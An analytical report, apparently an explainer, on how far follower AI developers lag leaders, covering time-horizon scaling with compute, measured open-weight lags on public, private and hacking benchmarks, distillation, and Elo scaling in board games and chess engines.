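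Researchers report different results on how often current systems recover from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on long tasks to a single early mistake that the model rarely notices or reverses, though the paper uses small samples and calls this finding directional. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), 39% to 44% of the successful runs on 36 tasks included an error that the system then diagnosed and fixed. The two results are compatible, because the second covers only successful runs and so leaves out those that failed because of an unrepaired error.

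Some steps also matter more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the system, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. A model with 99% accuracy per step would avoid a fatal error 37% of the time if a mistake on any of the 98 steps were fatal, but 98% of the time if only mistakes on those two were. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so the number of steps a model takes partly reflects its mistakes. The time the task takes a person is a more stable measure.

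### From training compute to time horizon

METR's time horizon uses that yardstick, because it relates a model's success rate to the time people took on the same tasks. If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, and the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon should rise as a power of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for this relation in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods stay nearly the same within each family, while compute varies by about four orders of magnitude across the dataset. When they plotted log horizon against log compute and allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for models that had too little training data for their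 size.

Their slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. Ho and colleagues' index implies a horizon four times as long for ten times the compute, which is fairly close. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 would make it only 1.4 times as long. The simple account of errors per step therefore predicts the right kind of curve but underestimates how much compute helps.

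Most of the 30 points are time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues estimated by converting the Qwen models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. They tested only the Llama models on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than METR usually does. Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, which suggests that about 27 of the 30 points are conversions. Any error in the conversion affects all of those points, and the straight line may partly result from the conversion method.

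The line also levels off slightly at the top. A curve that allowed for this explained 97% of the variation. If the flattening is real and the compute ratio stays fixed, the ratio between the leader's and follower's horizons would shrink slowly as compute grows instead of staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their evidence decisive.

In their model, the leader's advantage also depends on whether efficiency gains are shared, because better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute too. If every developer benefits from the same discoveries, a leader with ten times a follower's compute has a horizon 2.8 times as long. If each developer instead had to make its own discoveries, with a research budget proportional to its compute, the leader's horizon would be almost eight times as long, based on the returns they cite for research at OpenAI.

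### One trend with two kinds of gap

The simulation that Fogelson and colleagues built on METR's data shows that one trend can widen one gap and close others. Shared progress in chips and algorithms multiplies the follower's effective compute by 3.8 a year, and extra spending raises the leader's factor to 11.4. The follower therefore moves along the trend at 55% of the leader's speed, which is the ratio of the logarithms of those two factors.

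They then turn horizons into success rates. According to METR, a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, so cutting a task to about a fifth of its length multiplies the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. The leader in the opening example, with four times the follower's odds, therefore has a horizon about five times as long.

The table shows what the published constants give at the start of each year.

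| Year | Leader's 50% horizon | Follower's 50% horizon | Gap in horizon (hours) | Success gap, 4-minute tasks (points) | Success gap, 1-hour tasks (points) | Success gap, 4-hour tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.5 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 8 | 6 | 33 | 41 |
| 2029 | 97 hours | 4.3 hours | 93 | 2 | 20 | 42 |
| 2031 | 1,044 hours | 16 hours | 1,028 | 1 | 8 | 22 |

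The gap in horizon grows without limit, while each gap in success rates rises and then falls, as the theorems on bounded measures imply. On any one date, the ratio of the two models' odds of success is the same for all three task lengths. At the start of 2027, for example, the ratio is about 5.8, which gives a gap of six percentage points on four-minute tasks and 41 on four-hour tasks.

The leader's horizon grows so much faster than the follower's because the simulation also assumes that the leader's spending keeps outgrowing the follower's. If the ratio of their compute stayed fixed, so would the ratio of their horizons, though the difference in hours would still grow. Fogelson and colleagues also note that time horizon has shown sharply diminishing returns to the compute a model uses while working on a task. A measure with no maximum can therefore still level off if developers rely on this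 kind of compute.

The simulation's timeline is already out of date. Its seven-month doubling time gives the leader a horizon of about eight hours in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Faster doubling would make the peaks come earlier but not change their height, as long as the follower still moved at 55% of the leader's speed.

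### Where the hours run out

A measure with no upper limit in theory can still be limited by the test behind it. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. When the model completes nearly all of them, the data give a minimum for its horizon but no useful maximum.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. On the slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, moving a model from the bottom of that interval to the top would take almost 300 times the compute.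 At this level, METR could not reliably distinguish a leader from a follower with a small fraction of its compute. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models on work that bears on AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage of the update. Time horizons kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations they produced useful.

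Longer tasks therefore make it possible to compare the models again only on work that someone can check, and the gap may be different on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's figures suggest, and that at OpenAI they have grown more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Its evidence comes from two leading companies, so it doesn't show how far behind a follower would be on the same work.

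Time horizon could also stop being informative. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), discusses systems with an infinite horizon, which could complete tasks of any length but would not be able to do everything. Such a system would have to repair all its serious mistakes. Once the leader reached that point, its lead in hours would be infinite until the follower got there too, and the lead would then vanish. Measuring any remaining difference, such as in speed or in the difficulty of the problems the models can solve, would require another metric.

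### Two engineers, two measures

Which gap matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI coding systems. One reviews the code every few hours and wants each batch to be right. The other wants the system to work unattended for as long as possible, with a tolerable risk of failure.

For the engineer who reviews, the right measure is success within a fixed interval, which cannot exceed 100%. Her reason to pay for the leader's model therefore fades, though slowly. In the simulation, the follower's model completes 52% of four-hour tasks at the start of 2029, against 94% for the leader's. If checking costs little and she can rerun failures, the follower's model is the better buy when an attempt costs less than about 55% of the leader's price. This threshold rises to 77% by 2031 and continues towards 100%, at which point the two models are interchangeable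 for her purposes.

An engineer who delegates work to a model has to step in half as often each time the horizon doubles. If he accepts one failure in five, at the start of 2031 he could hand the leader's model about 209 hours of work at a time and the follower's about three. A project that would take a person 1,000 hours would need about five handovers with the leader's model and more than 300 with the follower's. Cheaper chips would not reduce the time he spends on each handover.

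Whether a follower's model is good enough can depend on the task, even for the same person. Someone building a website can usually divide the job into pages and check each one, so a follower's model may soon be enough for that. But if a fault appears only when a whole system runs, the person looking for it may have no useful point at which to check the work, and dividing the job well may be the hardest part.

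## Are followers closing the gap overall?

On most public measures in 2026, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. (People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.) Open-weight models are further behind on tests with secret questions. Whether the lag has been shrinking depends on the measure and the starting date.

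Researchers usually measure the gap by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Most leading open-weight developers are now Chinese companies with far less compute than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so open-weight and closed models are reasonable proxies for followers and leaders. They were worse proxies in 2024, when Meta's best open-weight model used about as much training compute as its closed rivals.

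### Measured lags

Several of the measurements below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI published the oldest of these in October 2025 and repeated the comparison in May 2026 with newer models and a revised method. It has also compared Chinese models with American ones. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, gives newer results for particular skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests.

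| Follower | Measure | Period or date | Lag (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics chip | General performance | August 2025 | 12 or less | Epoch AI |
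| Open-weight models | Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Open-weight models | Hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The rise in the ECI lag from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that followers are falling further behind. The older figure has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two calculations use different rules.

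For the newer figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers redrew the benchmark results at random many times and refitted the index each time. An open-weight model counted as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. This rule favors the open-weight model, and when the researchers required its actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

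For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. Under a rule that allows for statistical noise, the two can count as level, and we can measure the lag from the next clear advance by a closed model.

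The gap in points supports the longer estimate. It averaged 8 points between January and May 2026, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so six or seven months seems a better estimate from the ECI than the headline figure of four.

Chinese models lagged by twice as much as open-weight models over nearly the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because Epoch AI allowed Chinese models a margin of only one point when deciding whether they had caught up. It is also because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25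 operations to train, and gives a figure it calls speculative, 2.7 × 10^25, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta therefore probably used at least as much training compute as Anthropic, so this case is weak evidence about whether a follower can catch up with a fraction of the compute.

### How far behind on hacking?

The hacking results matter most to governments, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters are public. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models of four months earlier.

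Open-weight models were further behind on longer attacks. One of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps to break into, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the test, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier in hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

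AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the four-month lag in mid-2026 means open-weight models had narrowed the gap. But it means only that GLM-5.2 had reached the level closed models reached in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably led all open-weight models on hacking at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, and according to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

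A model six months behind the leaders can still be harmful. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Public and private tests

As with SWE-bench Verified, a model that has trained on a public benchmark's questions, or on close imitations of them, can score well without being much better at anything else. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret, which makes them harder to prepare for. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

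The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The method produced about 110 lags.

The analysts dated each lag by the open-weight model's release. Dating it by the closed model's release would have made recent lags look too short, because it would leave out thresholds that no open-weight model has passed yet. On both public and private tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

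Most of the known flaws in this method make the lag look longer than it is:

- The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Test owners usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early.
- Owners of private tests often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. A badly configured host can lower a model's score.
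- Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through the companies' own services.

The analysts also had to discard thresholds where a benchmark had never tested an important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgments, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to keep a lag that it had discarded. The true lag on private tests is therefore probably a little under eight to ten months. That would still be longer than the lag on public tests, and Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

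Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, explains how followers keep up on public tests. Developers now train models largely in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatically checked results. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese companies to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index for which someone can build a similar environment.

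He thinks the models' scores reflect real strength, but that the models are less robust in use, for example in very long sessions, and far behind on a few unusual tests such as ARC-AGI-2. He expects open-weight models to struggle more as the leaders move into accounting, law and health care, where public training data are scarcer than in coding.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The best evidence for narrowing comes from the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag of open-source models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 that June. These figures use the 2026 version of the index for every model. Its tests are hard for older models, so the ranking of models from 2023 is unreliable, but this matters less for the fall in the lag since 2024.

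In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the lags on the same index, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, the founder of the company Doubleword, did not take the date very seriously. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately.

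The forecast already looks wrong. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model, 58 points. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and claimed the highest score of any open-weight model. For the lag to reach zero, an open-weight model would have to gain about 12 points in ten weeks, even if the leading models did not improve. In June, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but neither suggests that parity is close.

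There is also no reason to expect such a line to reach zero. Under the lag formula, faster progress across the field shortens the lag, but a follower has no lag only if it has as much effective compute as the leader. The field has sped up. Epoch AI puts progress on the ECI at 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The same 7-point gap would be a lag of 14 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

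The same problem affects the most detailed argument that the gap is narrowing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that a single set of benchmarks cannot cover several years, because each benchmark belongs to the period that produced it. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose about four typical tests for each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

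The time open-weight models took to close the gap roughly halved with each era. In the early era, which began with GPT-3.5, none closed it until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

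That is good evidence that abilities spread faster than they used to, but weaker evidence of how far followers are from the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, it was still six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, and GPT-5.4 Pro was already more than a month old. Cloutier and colleagues also note that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days in the early era. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

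Much of the disagreement about the trend comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had the longest lag on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks later, had the shortest lag in the 17-benchmark analysis. A trend line is therefore bound to fall if it starts at V3 and rise if it starts at R1. Dborin's flat average seems the fairest summary of the whole period.

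### What compute ratio would produce these lags?

The lag formula can also convert a lag into a ratio of effective compute. If both developers' effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the follower is *t* years behind, the leader has *g^t* times the follower's effective compute. With chips and algorithms improving at the rates of Gundlach and colleagues and spending tripling every year, *g* is about 11.8. A lag of four months then implies a ratio of 2.3, and a lag of seven months implies 4.2.

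Actual spending differs by much more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. For a tenfold difference, the formula predicts a lag of about 11 months, which is longer than most public measures show. The measured lags are what the formula would predict if these followers had 2.4 to 4.4 times as much compute as they do.

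The size of this discrepancy depends heavily on *g*. The table gives the compute ratios that lags of 4, 7 and 10 months imply at different growth rates, and the lag that each rate predicts for a tenfold ratio. All rows except the first and the one for the pace of the ECI are based on chips improving 1.4-fold and spending tripling each year.

| Assumption about yearly growth | *g* | Ratio from a 4-month lag | Ratio from a 7-month lag | Ratio from a 10-month lag | Lag at a tenfold ratio (months) |
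|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 2.8-fold, constant budgets | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Algorithms 2.8-fold | 11.8 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 11 |
| Algorithms 6-fold | 25 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 15 | 9 |
| Pace of the ECI frontier | 38 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 21 | 8 |
| Compute for a given level falls 16-fold | 67 | 4.1 | 12 | 33 | 7 |
| Compute for a given level falls 60-fold | 252 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 | 5 |

The 6-fold rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for frontier models. The ECI rate uses their Llama slope of 0.39 units of ability for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that ability scale and about 24 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points. A frontier rising 14 points a year is therefore advancing as if effective compute grew about 38-fold a year.

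The same conversion turns the gap in points into a compute ratio without any assumption about growth. A gap of 8 points corresponds to a ratio of about eight, which is close to the difference in spending. This figure is rough, because the slopes of the three Llama families would put it anywhere between about 6 and 18, and Ho and colleagues measured those slopes on models much smaller than the current frontier. But it suggests that the puzzle is smaller than the comparison at 11.8 implies, and that much of it comes from using too low a growth rate.

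### Why are followers closer than their budgets suggest?

**Tests that overstate followers' ability.** The discrepancy nearly disappears on private benchmarks. The lags there, eight to ten months, imply compute ratios of 5 to 8 if *g* is 11.8, and of about 9 to 15 if it is 25. If private benchmarks are closer to real ability, little of the discrepancy is left to explain.

Published lags run from one release date to another, but the leader may have had its model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. Adding those 114 days to a seven-month lag makes it almost 11 months, which is what the formula predicts for a tenfold ratio. Adding the full 114 days somewhat overcorrects, because followers also take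 time to release their models, though they probably spend less time on safety tests. Epoch AI adds that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and an index of public models cannot include the unreleased ones.

Followers can reproduce leaders' discoveries by reading papers, hiring the leaders' researchers or learning that something is possible. This spreads progress, but it can't explain a lag shorter than the formula predicts, because the formula already assumes that followers receive every improvement immediately. In practice, improvements reach them late. Epoch AI points out that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them the need to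 do research.

To do better than the formula predicts, followers would have to find better algorithms than the leaders and keep them private. DeepSeek has produced some notable ones, and a shortage of compute gives developers a reason to try risky ideas for saving it. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Followers with open-weight models also tend to publish their methods, which leaders can then use.

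Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute without paying for it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but less than ten times, across a broad range of abilities. That is about the size of the discrepancy at a growth rate of 11.8. The evidence for the guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini does considerably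 worse on other tests.

Distillation has limits that should matter more over time. Leaders can restrict their strongest models to selected customers, which leaves followers with weaker teachers. A model also learns to work through long tasks mainly by practising them, so a follower still needs its own training environments and the compute to run them. Lambert thinks people who credit distillation for China's progress underestimate how much cheap environments contribute.

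The compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached may fall faster than the frontier advances. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found the least training compute that any model had used to reach each level of the Artificial Analysis index by each date, then fitted a trend to those minimums. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and almost 60-fold on a weighted average of all levels. Either rate would reduce the predicted lag for a tenfold ratio to between five and seven months (see the last two rows of the table).

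The estimate is very uncertain. The rates for individual levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the analyst estimated 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability and so made later models look efficient. Without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong as stated, but thought this was a large drop from removing two models. Other objections remain. Newer models are better prepared for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which the training figures omit. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

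GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. Over that interval, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.3 at a rate of 6-fold a year, or by a factor of seven at 60-fold a year. The comparison is hard to interpret because the rest of the difference in compute could come from distillation, an error in the estimate for GPT-5, or OpenAI not using its compute very efficiently.

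The rapid fall in cost reflects every cheaper way of reaching an old capability level, including distillation and tuning to benchmarks, so it partly describes the same fact as the short lag and does not independently explain it. It does show that a follower's lag depends on how fast old abilities become cheap, and that could happen much faster than new discoveries.

The lag also depends on whether the compute ratio between leaders and followers changes. Epoch AI guesses that the overall ratio has not changed much, and that this is why followers have neither caught up nor fallen far behind. American companies are now building data centers on a scale that Chinese companies cannot easily match while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Chinese companies can still rent foreign computing power or smuggle chips, and domestic production may catch up in the longer run. If a tenfold ratio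 became thirtyfold while effective compute kept growing 11.8-fold a year, the follower's lag would increase by a little over five months.

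## Which capabilities may have no ceiling?

Contests are the best-studied candidates for ability without a ceiling. A player's result depends on an opponent who can also improve, rather than on a test with a maximum score. Researchers have also trained hundreds of game-playing programs with different amounts of compute and matched them against each other, which isolates the effect of compute better than comparing commercial language models does.

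### Why the odds of winning depend on the compute ratio

Chess organizations rate players on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If player *i* has rating *r_i* and player *j* has rating *r_j*, the expected score of player *i* is

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))*

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%.

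The Bradley-Terry model describes the same thing by giving each player a strength, *γ*, and setting the expected score to *γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)*. Fogelson and colleagues, crediting Toby Ord, compare this to a lottery in which each player holds *γ* tickets and a single draw picks the winner. Elo is strength on a logarithmic scale, *r = 400 log₁₀ γ*.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds *c* Elo points. A player with compute *C* then has a rating of *c log₁₀ C* plus a constant, so its strength is proportional to *C^(c/400)*. Dividing the leader's strength by the follower's gives the leader's odds of winning:

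*odds = R^α, where α = c/400*

The result depends on *R*, the compute ratio, but not on the size of the budgets or the efficiency that both players share. With an exponent of 0.6 and a ratio of 10, the odds are 4 to 1 and the leader scores 80%, whether the budgets are around 10^15 operations or 10^25. Scores on a test converge because both developers approach the same maximum, but the leader's score against the follower stays at 80% because the opponent improves at the same rate.

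### Measured returns in games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has no draws, and it gets harder as the board gets larger. Jones used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and every pair of saved versions played 1,024 games.

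On each board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute started flat at the level of random play, rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. At that rate of increase, the Elo formula implies that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games. Jones puts the figure at roughly two-thirds and compares Hex to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins that game two times in three, however many draws both have. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but says the match may be a coincidence.

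Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players line up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, training each configuration six times. The exponent for training compute was 0.55 in both games, although a player has at most 7 options per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. They could not explain why playing strength rises so much more steeply with compute in Hex. The difference may come from the type of game, or from Jones enlarging the networks in both depth and width.

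In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected historical data on chess and Go programs instead of training new ones. They fitted one line to 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and another to 104 observations of Go programs since 1990.

| Game | Compute measured | Elo per tenfold increase | Exponent *α* | Leader's score at twice the compute (%) | Leader's score at ten times the compute (%) |
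|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | In training | 500 | 1.25 | 70 | 95 |
| Connect Four | In training | 220 | 0.55 | 59 | 78 |
| Pentago | In training | 220 | 0.55 | 59 | 78 |
| Chess | In play | 242 | 0.61 | 60 | 80 |
| Go | In play | 246 | 0.62 | 61 | 80 |

The video games that Zheng and colleagues studied gave similar slopes of 241 and 224 points, but the chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than the rest. Algorithms improved over the same decades as hardware, and the regressions don't separate the two effects, so some of the 242 points probably comes from better algorithms. However, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, estimated about 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned their hardware. In Go, compute explains only 49% of the variation, and a typical program is about 400 points from the regression line, more than the effect of a tenfold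 difference in compute.

### Perfect play

Games small enough to check do have a ceiling. Neumann and Gros compared their Connect Four agents with a program that plays perfectly, and the straight line held until the agents came within 10 Elo points of it. Beyond that point, larger networks were no stronger. The Pentago line also flattened near the level of a benchmark player that used a 4-terabyte database of solved positions. Neumann and Gros left the agents on the plateau out of their fits, so the constant exponent applies only below it.

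In Jones's experiment, the ceiling rises with board size. Each step up in size adds about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute can therefore play perfectly on a board one size smaller than the leader can. Followers catch up on any given board size, but the leader stays ahead on the next size up.

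More compute can also stop helping long before perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a West African game of capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not caused by reaching perfect play. In both games, many lines of play converge on a small set of endings, which therefore appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks became better at these late positions, which matter little, and worse at important early ones. A leader in this situation could use a smaller network, but its extra compute would not help until someone found better settings, and followers could catch up in the meantime.

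### What draws do to the gap

Chess is too large to solve, so nobody can measure how far the best engines (chess-playing programs) are from perfect play. The strongest is usually Stockfish, which is free and runs on ordinary laptops. According to the Stockfish project, top engines now draw almost every game from balanced openings against rivals of similar strength. The project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner clearly outplayed its rival but scored only 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo points. Counting only the 21 decisive games would make the lead about 390 points.

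Frequent draws limit the rating gap between two chess engines. If 94% of games are drawn and the stronger engine wins the rest, it scores 53% and leads by 21 rating points. In a hobbyist's test on the forum thread *HERT book is drawish*, Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% of its games against itself, compared with 71% for the older Stockfish 11. In another hobbyist's test, reported in *Stockfish 17.1*, Uski recorded 391 draws in 400 games between versions 17 and 17.1.

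To separate engines again, testers start games from unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage, and let each engine play both sides. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl expected his set of such openings to cut draws in Stockfish's own tests from about 90% to about 50%. The measured gap between engines depends heavily on the openings used. Kaufman (2023) reported in *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* that Stockfish 16 beat version 15.1 by 45 points from unbalanced openings and by 11.5 from a standard set.

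The project's own figures, on its *Useful data* page, show what happens when both sides get more compute. Stockfish 17 played version 14 at two speeds and from both kinds of opening, with 71,680 games in each condition. The "pair rating" in the table is based on pairs of games played from the same opening with colors swapped. It compares what an engine gained in the pairs it won with what it gave up in the pairs it lost, ignoring tied pairs.

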